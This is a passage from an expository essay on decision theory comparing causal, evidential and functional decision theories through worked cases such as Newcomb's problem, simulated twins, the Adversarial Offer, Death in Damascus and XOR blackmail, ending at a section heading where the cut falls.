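Halfers and thirders don't disagree in every problem of this kind. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and on tails asks the agent for $100. On heads she pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. "Simulation-aware causal decision theory" assumes that she simulates the agent only on heads. The agent can then be in only one position for each side of the coin, so halfers and thirders both put c at one half, and handing over the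 money is worth $499,950 more than refusing.

### Why thirding agrees with the policy chosen in advance

Call the rule of choice, possibly random, that an agent would most want to have been following before the problem began the policy chosen in advance. Cooper and colleagues ask when causal decision theory can endorse it. They start from generalised thirding, on which the credence in a position is

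P(position) = expected number of times she is in that position / expected number of positions she is in altogether.

The agent values each act by weighting its causal effects in each position by these credences, holding fixed what she does everywhere else. A policy, like a single act, is ratifiable if it passes Jeffrey's test. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that the policy chosen in advance is always ratifiable for a causal agent who uses generalised thirding, provided that only exact copies depend on her choice.

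To see why, suppose she shifts her policy very slightly towards some act, so that she performs it slightly more often in every position. For a small enough shift, the change in her average result is the sum of the act's causal effects in all the positions, each weighted by how often she expects to be in that position. That sum is proportional to how much better a thirder thinks the act is than her current policy. If the policy is already the best, no small shift improves it, so no act can look better to a thirder. A halfer uses different weights, so her sum can have the wrong sign.

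### Predictions that aren't exact copies

Cooper and colleagues then drop the restriction to exact copies. They suppose that if the agent performs an act with probability p, another party performs it with probability F(p), and they ask what conditions F must meet for the result to still hold.

Their running example is a prisoner's dilemma between two twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora takes a sleeping drug that stops her forming memories and wakes twice to face the choice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. In one version she cooperates at each waking with probability

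F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³,

where p is Dorothea's own probability of cooperating. This looks arbitrary, but Theodora would behave in exactly this way if at each waking she ran three simulations of Dorothea and did what the majority did five times out of six. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives a credence of 6/7 to being simulated.

Her average result is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². It is highest, at about 2.19, when p is about 0.88, and that policy is ratifiable. Two other policies are also ratifiable: never cooperating, which averages 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36, which averages about 1.68 and is the worst policy available. The theorem guarantees that the best policy is ratifiable, but it doesn't rule out worse ones. If Dorothea follows causal decision theory and starts out expecting to defect, she finds that defecting is better, and so she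 defects.

An exact model with a fixed number of simulations exists only if F is a polynomial that can be written, in terms of the probabilities of the acts, without negative coefficients. The function 4p(1 − p) fails this condition. It equals 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0, so a predictor simulating an agent who tosses a fair coin would have to be certain that the agent's p isn't 0. She can't be certain, because however many simulations she runs, they might all come out as they would if p were 0.

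If F is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, a large enough number of simulations approximates it as closely as one likes. The best policies in the approximate problems then converge on the best policies in the original. If F also has a well-defined slope everywhere, Cooper and colleagues can do without explicit simulations. Their "generalised generalised thirding" weights each position by a number tied to how the behaviour there responds to small changes in the agent's policy. They apply it to a second version of the twins' problem, in which Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, and Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). Dorothea gives 1/6 to being herself and 5/6 to being at one of Theodora's wakings. Cooperating costs her 2 in the first case and gains her 3 × 0.2 in the second, so it is better by

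5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

It is hard to read the 5/6 as an ordinary belief. The predictor's computer gave Neal's agent a reason to wonder which of two thinking beings she was. The second version of the twins' problem does not specify that Theodora runs a copy of anyone, yet Dorothea must act as though she were probably inside Theodora's head, while still caring only about Dorothea's sentence. Cooper and colleagues suggest this may be because an agent should treat anything sure to act exactly as she does as a copy of herself, whatever it is made of. A causal decision theorist who doubts that can accept the result for literal simulations and reject it for twins.

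Ordinary evidence about who one is can also make the policy chosen in advance fail the causal test. If the twins wear shoes of different colours, each can look down and see which twin she is, and on the usual approach she then gives no credence to being the other. Cooper and colleagues therefore leave such observations out of their main model. They also judge policies by an evidential standard, asking how well an agent does given that she follows the policy. By a causal standard, an adult would still choose a policy of taking both boxes if the predictor had gone by her DNA at birth.

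### Poisoned wine and a box that is always empty

Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems where F jumps, no reasonable self-locating belief helps. In their example, an agent can drink a bottle of wine that the predictor poisoned the day before if she foresaw any chance, however small, that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink.

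Suppose the agent expects not to drink. If she is the real agent, the wine is certainly good and drinking it would gain her 1. If she is the predictor's forecast, her choice makes no difference, because nobody is going to drink. Drinking therefore looks better unless she is certain that she isn't real, or gives some credence to a poisoned bottle that she knows doesn't exist.

The trouble comes from the words "any chance at all". If the predictor instead runs one simulation and poisons the wine if the copy drinks, an agent who drinks with probability p averages

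p(1 − p) − 100p² = p − 101p².

The best policy is now to drink with probability 1/202. Causal reasoning gives the same answer. If she drinks with probability p, drinking is worth 1 − 101p if she is real and −101p if she is simulated. With credence one half in each position, these average to zero at p = 1/202. More simulations push the best probability closer to zero. Only a predictor who could detect every nonzero probability of drinking would produce the jump.

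The results also require that the agent and her simulations randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show this with two closed boxes, either of which the agent may buy for $1. The predictor runs a copy of her and puts $3 in whichever box the copy doesn't buy, or in a random one if the copy buys neither. An agent who can randomise independently of her copy should pick a box at random, as causal decision theory with thirding recommends. She then finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average.

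If her random choices always match the copy's, any box she takes is empty, and the best policy is to take neither. But an agent who expects to take neither thinks the $3 is equally likely to be in either box. Taking one would gain her 50 cents on average if she is real and make no difference if she is simulated, so she takes a box and loses a dollar. Cooper and colleagues find that no other expectation about her own choice would lead her to leave the boxes alone.

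### Death's copy and the second button

*Death in Damascus* has the same structure. Suppose Death decides where to go by running a copy of the man, and that the man and the copy each choose Damascus with probability q. If the man is real, going to Damascus saves him if the copy chose Aleppo, which has probability 1 − q. If he is the copy, choosing Damascus sends Death there, and the real man survives if he goes to Aleppo, which also has probability 1 − q. Choosing Damascus therefore gives the real man a 1 − q chance of survival in either case, and choosing Aleppo gives him a chance of q. The man's credence that he is the copy doesn't affect these values, and only q = 1/2 is stable, just as when he is certain that he is real.

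His doubts do help a little when travelling to one city lowers his payoff more than travelling to the other. If survival is worth 1 and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 0.1, a man who is sure he is real settles at q = 0.55. A man who thinks he is equally likely to be the copy subtracts only half as much, because a copy makes no journey, and he settles at q = 0.525, which is the best policy he could have chosen in advance.

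Both figures assume that he can randomise independently of the copy. If he can't, he has the same problem as before, because whichever city he is sure to choose, the other looks better to him, whether he is real or the copy.

Button is an even harder case for this repair, because both duplicates are real people, not simulations, and both will receive real money. Pushing is worth the same to the agent in either room, so it makes no difference whether she knows which room she is in, and the advice still reverses at 110/119.

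In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, an agent's uncertainty about which twin she is favours cooperation only if she would want the same person to benefit in either case. If each twin cares about her own money, defecting earns her $1,000 more whichever twin she is. If both care only about the left twin's money, an agent who might be either has a reason to cooperate, because cooperating would cause the left twin to gain $1,000,000 if the agent is the right twin and to lose $1,000 if she is the left.

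### Simulating both players together

Two players with separate interests can still make use of such uncertainty if a simulation includes both of them. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine two programs about to play a prisoner's dilemma. A device first simulates both programs playing it and shows the real pair the result. One simulation isn't enough to make them cooperate. A player who has watched the simulation knows that she is real and that her choice can no longer influence the other's, so both defect whatever they saw.

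The device in their main proposal gives the simulated players a device of their own, and so on downwards. To stop this going on forever, each device refuses to run a simulation with some small probability, say 1 percent. Let r be the probability that it does run one:

```
play(strategy1, strategy2):
    with probability r:
        history = play(strategy1, strategy2)
    otherwise:
        history = empty
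    add the pair (strategy1(history), strategy2(history)) to history
    return history
```

The last pair of choices in the history belongs to the real players, and only those choices earn anything. When r is 0.99, there are 99 simulations on average. Each player sees the rounds below her but can't tell how many are above.

Now let both players cooperate unless they have seen somebody defect, and defect if they have. Suppose that cooperation pays each of them $1,000,000 and mutual defection $1,000, as in the twins' version. A player who has seen only cooperation has a credence of 1 − r that she is real. If she defects and is real, she gains $1,000. If she is simulated, everyone above her sees the defection and defects, and her real counterpart loses $999,000. Defecting is worse when

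999,000r > 1,000(1 − r),

which holds for any r above 0.001. With Dorothea's payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, defection gains 2 or loses 1, so r has to be above two thirds.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to repeating the same game, with probability r of another round after each one. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. A player cooperates here because the other player may be watching from a higher level, whereas in a repeated game she cooperates because the other player will remember what she did.

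The dispute between halfers and thirders hardly matters here, because by the time a player chooses, she knows how many rounds lie below her, and that number is different for each position she could be in. Most ways of forming self-locating beliefs then agree that the probability of being n levels below reality is rⁿ(1 − r). The two programs also don't have to be copies of each other. Each has an ordinary causal reason to cooperate, so someone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can accept the argument.

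It still relies on two of Neal's assumptions, that the simulated players care about the real payoffs and that they cannot tell they are simulated. Kovarik and colleagues consider the worry that a capable agent could always expose the simulation by running some randomly chosen experiment. They distinguish their proposal from Adam Elga's case in which someone threatens to torture simulated copies of a villain called Dr. Evil. That threat wouldn't move an agent who cares only about what happens in reality.

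Repetition makes many outcomes stable besides the fair one. If r is high enough, any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on her. One player could insist on defecting against a cooperating partner whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten, and enforce this by threatening to defect forever. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect that players would agree to use the device only if everyone did better with it than without it.

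The device can't help the duplicates in Button. If they can't randomise, they match in every round and get at most 10 euros each. But a player with her own source of randomness can guarantee herself an average of about 16.8 euros, whatever the other does, by pushing with probability 110/119. No equilibrium of a repeated game gives a player less than she can guarantee herself. A player who can't randomise has even more reason not to always push, since she knows what the other will do in each round and could get 100 euros by doing the opposite.

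## Is this a failure of the theory or only bad luck?

In Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma between twins, causal decision theory recommends that an agent who is sure she isn't a simulation take both boxes, or defect, because doing so is better by $1,000 whatever the other party does. The recommendation is the same at every simulation layer, and further deliberation doesn't change it. Yet agents who follow it usually end up with $1,000, while those who ignore it usually end up with $1,000,000.

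Causalists defend the advice with the dominance argument. If one act turns out better than another in every situation the agent might be in, and her choice can't affect which situation that is, she should choose the better act. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by James Joyce that makes this feel natural. On Monday, a rich psychologist meets someone on her way to the bank and offers her $1,000. He tells her that on Friday he predicted her answer and paid $1,000,000 into her account if he expected her to refuse. Her balance is already settled, so turning down the $1,000 won't add to it.

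Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* uses the argument against evidential decision theory. A game-show contestant may take box L or box M. If the forecast was L, there is $100 in L and $110 in M. If it was M, there is nothing in L and $10 in M. The forecasts are 90 percent reliable, so L has an evidential value of $90 and M has one of $20. The contestant is playing for an orphan called Oliver, who can see into both boxes. Oliver begs the contestant to take M, as he would whatever he saw. The producers then offer to let Oliver reveal the contents, and threaten to take $60 from him if the contestant won't listen. An evidentialist refuses, because he knows that he would take M if he listened. He values that at $20, and values refusing and taking L at $30, even after the $60 is taken.

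Gallow doubts that a rational person would spend Oliver's money to avoid accurate information about what is best for Oliver. An evidentialist can reply that contestants who refuse to listen still leave Oliver with $30 on average, while those who listen leave him with $20.

### Why aren't causal decision theorists rich?

People usually object to the dominance argument by asking why causal decision theorists aren't rich if they're so smart. Suppose 100 people take one box, 100 take both, and the predictor is right about 99 people in each group.

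| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 99 people get $1,000,000 | 1 person gets $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1 person gets $1,001,000 | 99 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers, but two-boxers get $1,000 more when we compare only people with a full box or only people with an empty one. The usual causalist answer, which Gallow attributes to Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce, is that one-boxers are richer because the predictor usually gives them more money to choose from, and that having better opportunities is no sign of rationality. Causalists also say, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Carlsmith illustrates this with a predictor who pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio, a belief that might be worth acquiring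 even though it is false.

A causalist can also agree that an agent should prepare for Newcomb's problem by becoming disposed to take one box, as long as she does so before the forecast. The Encyclopedia describes this as a way to reconcile the two sides, in which cultivating the disposition is rational even though the act it leads to is not.

Greene thinks the dispute is about which experiment to run. If an experimenter varies people's acts while holding the contents of the boxes fixed, people who take both boxes earn more. If she varies the decision theory that people follow and lets the predictor respond, people whose theory recommends taking one box earn more. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes to measure a theory by the results of enforcing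 it across a population, for example through education. In Newcomb's problem, the results would then depend largely on whether the education came before the prediction.

Evidential decision theory can fail the same test. Suppose both boxes are transparent. An evidentialist who sees the million takes both boxes, because she already knows the million is there and leaving the $1,000 would not be evidence of any further gain. An accurate predictor foresees this and usually leaves the million out. Greene points out that causalists and evidentialists both tend to end up poor in this version, while someone who would still leave the $1,000 tends to end up rich. Causalists' low earnings in Newcomb's problem are therefore a weak argument for evidential decision theory in particular.

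### A twin who hands out no rewards

Carlsmith finds a case without a predictor more convincing. In it, a deterministic AI system and its distant copy each want money only for themselves, and each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. Since they are sure to choose alike, either both get the million or both get the thousand. Carlsmith calls taking the thousand "totally crazy". He thinks the argument for sending the million is as good after the copying as before it, so he doesn't need to appeal to a disposition the agent should have acquired earlier.

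It is harder to say that this case rewards irrationality, because the twin isn't examining people or paying them for how they think. If taking the thousand is rational, the agent ends up poor because her twin is rational too.

The comparison of opportunities carries over to the twin case. An agent whose twin sends the million chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while one whose twin takes the thousand chooses between nothing and $1,000. Either way, she gets $1,000 more by taking the thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel argued that Newcomb's problem keeps its character even when the prediction is certain to be right, and the same reasoning applies to a twin who is certain to choose as the agent does. But it seems wrong to call the agent's poor position bad luck, because the twin's choice results from the same deliberation as her own.

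Carlsmith adds that the two outcomes in which the twins choose differently aren't available. A causalist can answer that if the agent is going to take the thousand, the outcome in which both send the million isn't available either. Anyone who deliberates in a deterministic world considers acts that the past has already ruled out. Carlsmith accepts this but concludes that if someone makes the copy on Monday and the twins choose on Friday, the agent's choice settles what its state on Monday was always going to lead to. Anyone who had stored another copy on Monday could run it afterwards and see the same choice.

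Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, and taking both boxes when the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. Such a predictor might use a person's age, birthplace and grades, which stay the same if she changes her mind in front of the boxes. Someone whose birthplace suggests that she will take both has been unlucky. Bad luck is a much less convincing explanation for exact copies, because a change of mind would be part of the program that both of them run.

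### An offer the buyer could decline

A causal agent never loses money in Newcomb's problem, because she expects the opaque box to be empty and so wouldn't pay more than about $1,000 to play. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which she would lose money she could have kept.

They call it the Adversarial Offer. A seller has two closed boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he has no source of randomness that she can't predict. His gains and losses are as follows:

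| | Forecast: B1 | Forecast: B2 | Forecast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted B1, B2 and neither. B1 contains money unless she predicted B1, and B2 contains money unless she predicted B2. So

P(money in B1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in B2) = p₀ + p₁

The two boxes' probabilities of containing the $3 add up to 1 + p₀, because the probabilities of the buyer's three choices add up to 1. The total is at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more of containing the $3. That box looks worth at least $1.50, so the causal formula values buying it for $1 at 50 cents or more. Declining is worth nothing, so the buyer buys a box.

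But the seller is right three times in four, so the box he picks contains money only a quarter of the time. On average he gains

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Once the causal agent has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. If she predicts him by running an exact copy, the box is certainly empty and he loses his dollar. An evidential agent expects to lose 25 cents by buying either box, so he buys neither.

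The seller can still profit if she is right less than 75 percent of the time. If her accuracy is 60 percent, she can put $2.20 in the boxes instead of $3. One box still looks worth at least $1.10 to the buyer, but the box he buys is worth only 88 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate that any accuracy above one half is enough if she chooses the amount well. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, who has no obvious reason to give away a million dollars, anyone who can predict a causal agent has a financial reason to make him this offer.

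In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A causal buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He loses 20 cents for certain, although he could have refused on both days and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer blame Tuesday's decision for this, since an evidentialist would also pay on Monday if he expected to follow causal decision theory on Tuesday.

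### Staying undecided between the boxes

None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he becomes sure that he will buy one box, he expects the money to be in the other. If he becomes sure that he will decline, he expects both boxes to contain money and wants to buy one.

A causalist who asks for balanced deliberation can therefore deny that the buyer should simply choose a box. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, says that he should remain undecided between the two. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the box he takes is full half the time, and he gains 50 cents on average:

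0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

He has no reason to pay the 20 cents on Monday, and he does better than the evidentialist, who gets nothing.

The buyer's profit depends on how well the seller can predict the tie-breaker. If she predicts it correctly with probability r, he averages 3(1 − r) − 1, or 2 − 3r dollars. He makes money on average when r is below two thirds and loses an average of 25 cents when r is 0.75. If she has run an exact copy of him, including the tie-breaker, he again loses a dollar. Schwarz accepts that the problem then has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right, and says that declining seems better intuitively. For the case of a man who can pay to toss a coin against Death, he considered an extra rule that ranks states of mind by how well an agent could expect to do in each. That rule would also favour declining here,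 but it isn't part of the causal formula.

Giving the buyer a coin doesn't settle the matter. Tossing it never makes him better off by his own causal calculation, so he might break ties alphabetically instead, which the seller can predict. She might also watch him and empty both boxes if he tosses a coin. Randomising would then cause him to lose his dollar, so he would choose a box directly. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting a coin toss is less realistic than predicting a choice.

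### A loss that deliberation doesn't prevent

The Adversarial Offer combines unstable advice with an avoidable loss. Gallow describes a case in which the advice to pay is stable. The agent may take one of three boxes, A, B and C. The box she was predicted to end up with is empty. The next box in the order A, B, C, A contains $100, and the one after that contains a bill for $100. The predictions are right 80 percent of the time. She tells an assistant to take A, and he then offers to take B instead for $60.

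If she expects to keep A, then A is worth nothing on average and B is worth $70. If she expects to switch, A is worth −$70 and B is worth nothing. B is better by $70 either way, so she pays the $60 to switch, and further deliberation won't change her mind. The box she ends up with is worth nothing on average, so she loses $60 on average. She could have asked for B at the start for free.

There are therefore three different charges against causal decision theory, and they don't always come together:

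| Case | Earns less than evidentialists | Advice undoes itself | Predictable voluntary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma between exact twins | Yes | No | No |
| *Death in Damascus* | No | Yes | No |
| Gallow's paid switch | Yes | Not at the switch | Disputed |
| Adversarial Offer, tie-breaker foreseen | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he buys |

The man in Damascus can't settle on a city, but an evidentialist in his place is just as likely to die. The twins who defect earn little, but neither pays to enter the situation, and each would earn even less if she alone cooperated.

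Causalists disagree about whether the $60 is a voluntary loss. Gallow thinks the usual answer about poor opportunities fails here, because someone who refused to switch would earn more in the same environment. Schwarz replies that the environments differ. An agent who will switch probably has the bill in her first box and nothing in the second, while an evidentialist who will keep her first box probably has nothing in it and $100 in the second. Given what the boxes probably contain, the causal agent loses $60 by switching and would lose $100 by refusing.

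This answers the charge that she could have avoided the loss at the moment she paid. It works less well for the Adversarial Offer. Someone who declines probably does have better opportunities than someone who buys, since the two boxes he leaves behind are probably both full. But declining costs nothing however the seller has filled the boxes, so a poor environment can't explain why a buyer ends up with less money than he brought.

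### What else can a causalist say?

The most complete defence would be that nobody can predict a causal agent well enough to make the offer, so the voluntary loss would never arise. But people are often predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost. A deterministic program is even easier to predict, because a seller who has its code can run it. To keep this defence, a causalist would have to say that no such program can follow causal decision theory.

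Considering that he may be the simulation doesn't help the buyer either. As with the two closed boxes that Cooper and colleagues describe, a buyer who expects to decline still thinks that buying would pay if he is real and make no difference if he is simulated.

Some causalists might say that the Adversarial Offer is an unfair test because it is outside the theory's scope. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that it closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the theory's merits. They also want a theory that works for predictable agents, such as artificial ones. Armendt holds that an agent should do what looks best on her current beliefs. This view answers the charge that the theory's advice undoes itself, because advice can reasonably change when beliefs do, but it still leads the buyer to buy in the Adversarial Offer.

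Other replies are about the sequence of decisions. Gallow compares an agent's earlier and later selves to people who share a pasture. Each person acts rationally, but together they ruin it, and an agent who can't bind her later self can end up worse off in the same way. Schwarz objects that people who all cared only about the group's total wouldn't ruin the pasture, and that the agent's earlier and later selves both care only about her total winnings. Gallow's comparison might excuse paying the 20 cents on Monday, but it doesn't apply if the seller makes her offer only once, on Tuesday.

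Causalists have a good reason for changing their advice over time in Newcomb's problem. Committing to one box would affect the contents before the predictor examines the agent, but not afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. They consider a modified theory that requires the buyer to follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. He avoids the certain loss by refusing to pay the 20 cents, because a plan to buy nothing is better than a plan to pay. He can still lose money on the boxes, because the seller has already made her prediction by Monday and the causal formula therefore ranks a plan to buy one of the boxes above a plan to buy nothing. The modification also makes no difference to a single offer, which has no earlier decision, and it can make the advice in Newcomb's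 problem depend on trivial events. If the agent chose whether to eat a peppermint the day before the predictor examined her, the modified theory could require her to take one box, because she would have wanted to commit to that when she made the earlier choice.

Aversion to risk helps more in a related case, the Frustrater, which Solomon (2025) discusses in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*. An agent can take an envelope with $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. If a predictor expected her to take a box, all the money is in the other one. If he expected her to take the envelope, each box has $50. One box always looks worth at least $50, so an ordinary causal agent ignores the envelope, even after balanced deliberation. Solomon uses a rule by Lara Buchak that gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by squaring it.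 If the agent gives probability 0.5 to a forecast of the envelope and 0.25 to each box, either box is then worth

(0.75² + 0.25²) × $50 = $31.25,

which is less than $40. With a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, balanced deliberation leaves her about 85 percent likely to take the envelope.

The same rule helps the buyer in the Adversarial Offer only a little. He is indifferent between buying and declining when the square of a box's chance of being full is one third, which makes the chance about 0.58. If the seller's errors are split evenly between the other two forecasts, the chance reaches 0.58 when the buyer is only about 5 percent likely to decline. He therefore still usually buys a box, and if the seller can foresee which one, he usually loses his dollar.

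Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory, but they don't think a causalist must give up the dominance argument to escape it. Neither purchase is better than declining under every forecast, so the argument doesn't support buying. The buyer could consider several probability distributions instead of one, including one in which B1 is probably empty and another in which B2 is, and judge each act by its worst expected result. He would then decline the offer, while still taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defecting against a twin. This would prevent the voluntary loss but not the low earnings in those two problems. He would also have to keep considering all the distributions after deciding to decline. If he let the decision count as evidence about the forecast, he would expect both boxes to be full and would again want to buy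 one.

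## What do rival theories recommend in the same cases?

Suppose a robot expects that it and its copy will both take corridor A. To consider taking B instead, it has to assume something about the copy. If it assumes the copy would also take B, they collide and score nothing, but this sets aside its expectation that the copy will take A. If it assumes the copy would still take A, they pass each other and score 2 points each, but this sets aside its knowledge that the copy chooses as it does. Causal decision theory always makes the second assumption.

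Under the heading "impossible interventions", Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a causal decision theorist called Carl, who has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and is walking away with $1,000. Someone asks him what would have happened if he had taken one box, and he says he would have left with nothing. In the situation he describes, the perfect predictor has made a mistake. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336.

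Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that causal decision theorists imagine anything impossible. When a causal decision theorist imagines taking one box, she also imagines that her decision procedure chose one box. She keeps only the box's contents the same in the imagined case, and people can pick up empty boxes. Schwarz adds that if a box is empty, it is natural to say that anyone who took it would get an empty box. He accepts that with a very reliable predictor one can also read such a statement in a "backtracking" sense, which revises the past to fit the supposed act.

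This answer works well for predictors who sometimes make mistakes. With an exact copy, Carl would have to imagine one program giving two different outputs on the same inputs. That requires something like the small miracle in one brain that Schwarz used for Button. The agent is certain such a miracle won't happen, even though it isn't a contradiction.

### Two rules that keep the copies together

Functional decision theory is the rule to choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. Yudkowsky and Soares write the three theories in a common form, using Judea Pearl's notation do(X = x), which means setting X to x and updating only the things that depend on X. Each agent picks the a that gives the highest expected value:

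Evidential: E(value | act = a)

Causal: E(value | do(act = a))

Functional: E(value | do(output of my procedure = a))

The causal agent treats everything about the copy as independent of its own act. The functional agent treats both robots' movements as dependent on the output of the procedure they share, so it concludes that setting the output to A sends both into A. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) ranks the theories by how much they alter the starting world when evaluating an act. Causal decision theory alters it least, followed by functional decision theory and then evidential decision theory.

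With exact copies, evidential and functional decision theory assign each option the same expected utility. Both theories recommend that the robots go into A and that the duplicates in Button push.

For *Death in Damascus*, Yudkowsky and Soares value survival at $1,000,000, charge $1,000 for fleeing to Aleppo, and make Death a perfect predictor. Staying is then worth nothing and fleeing is worth −$1,000, so followers of both rival theories stay. If p is a causal agent's probability that Death is in Damascus, he is indifferent when

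1,000,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p − 1,000,

which gives p = 0.5005. If he settles there and lets a tie-breaker that Death can foresee choose his city, he flees almost half the time. He always dies, and on average he has also paid $499.50 in travel costs.

| Case | Causal decision theory | Evidential and functional | Best policy with separate randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | No stable choice | A: 1 point each | A with probability 2/3: 1.33 points |
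| Button | No stable choice | Push: €10 each | Push with probability 110/119: €16.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma between twins | Defect: $1,000 each | Cooperate: $1,000,000 each | Always cooperate: $1,000,000 |
| *Death in Damascus* | No stable choice | Stay: $0 | Stay about half the time: $499,500 |

Followers of the rival theories never get the 2 points or the 100 euros that come from acting differently from their copy. They accept that they can't, and choose the better of the two outcomes available to them.

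Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, think unstable problems are a better test of the theories than Newcomb's problem, because people disagree less about the right answer. They add a case with a third destination, Mount Olympus. In that case, functional decision theory recommends an option that is worse than another wherever Death has gone.

### Choosing the odds for both copies

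If the copies have separate sources of randomness, their shared procedure can output a probability instead of an act. When a functional agent considers taking A with probability p, it supposes that its copy does the same, so it chooses the value of p that is best when both use it, which is 2/3. An evidential agent also chooses 2/3 if it can choose a probability and its choice is evidence of the copy's.

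A causal robot can end up with the same odds, but it refuses to pay for the merchant's die, which the rivals would buy. The rivals also respond correctly if the two dice always match. The robots then collide every time and score p on average, so they set p = 1 and take A. Both rivals would also pay $1 for a coin that Death can't predict, which is worth $499,499 after subtracting its price and the travel costs.

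When the copies don't always receive the same amount, the best shared odds may be far from where a causal agent ends up. Suppose twins get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If each cooperates with probability p, her expected payoff is

3p² + 10p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 8p − 6p².

The best value of p is again 2/3. It earns each twin about 3.67, compared with 3 if both always cooperate and 1 if both follow causal decision theory and defect.

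However, a twin whose die tells her to cooperate will be tempted to ignore it. Her sister cooperates two thirds of the time, so she gets 2 on average by cooperating and 7 by defecting. An agent who follows functional decision theory obeys the die because if her procedure ignored it, her sister's would too. In the version of the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent compares policies, which are rules that assign an act to every observation. "Cooperate on a roll of one to four, otherwise defect" is a single option in this version.

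### Termites and other bad news

Evidential decision theory handles copies easily because it uses every correlation between an act and the rest of the world, including those due only to a common cause. In the smoking lesion problem, suppose that smoking is worth $1,000, avoiding cancer $1,000,000, and the lesion causes cancer 99 percent of the time. The evidential expected values can then be the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so an evidential agent gives up smoking although it does her no harm. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on her decision procedure.

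Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the smoking lesion example is badly confused. If everyone followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke, so smoking wouldn't be correlated with the lesion. As Schwarz points out, Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued that medical cases of this kind would have to be highly unusual.

The XOR blackmail case avoids that objection. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. She receives the letter. An evidentialist pays, because paying would show that the house has no termites and refusing would show that it does. She pays even if she knows exactly how she reasons, so the defence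 Ellery Eells offered for Newcomb's problem doesn't help her.

Paying has no effect on the termites. If one house in ten is infested, homeowners who would refuse to pay lose $100,000 on average. Those who would pay lose the same amount to termites, plus $1,000 whenever their house is sound, for an average of $100,900. Among people who actually receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, which an evidentialist could cite as a reason to pay. But that difference exists only because the predictor writes to payers when their houses are sound and to refusers when their houses are infested.

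An evidentialist's expectations about her own choices can also be self-fulfilling. In another example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, she sees taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has hit her and that she will lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1, as she expected.

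### Refusing to pay after the threat has arrived

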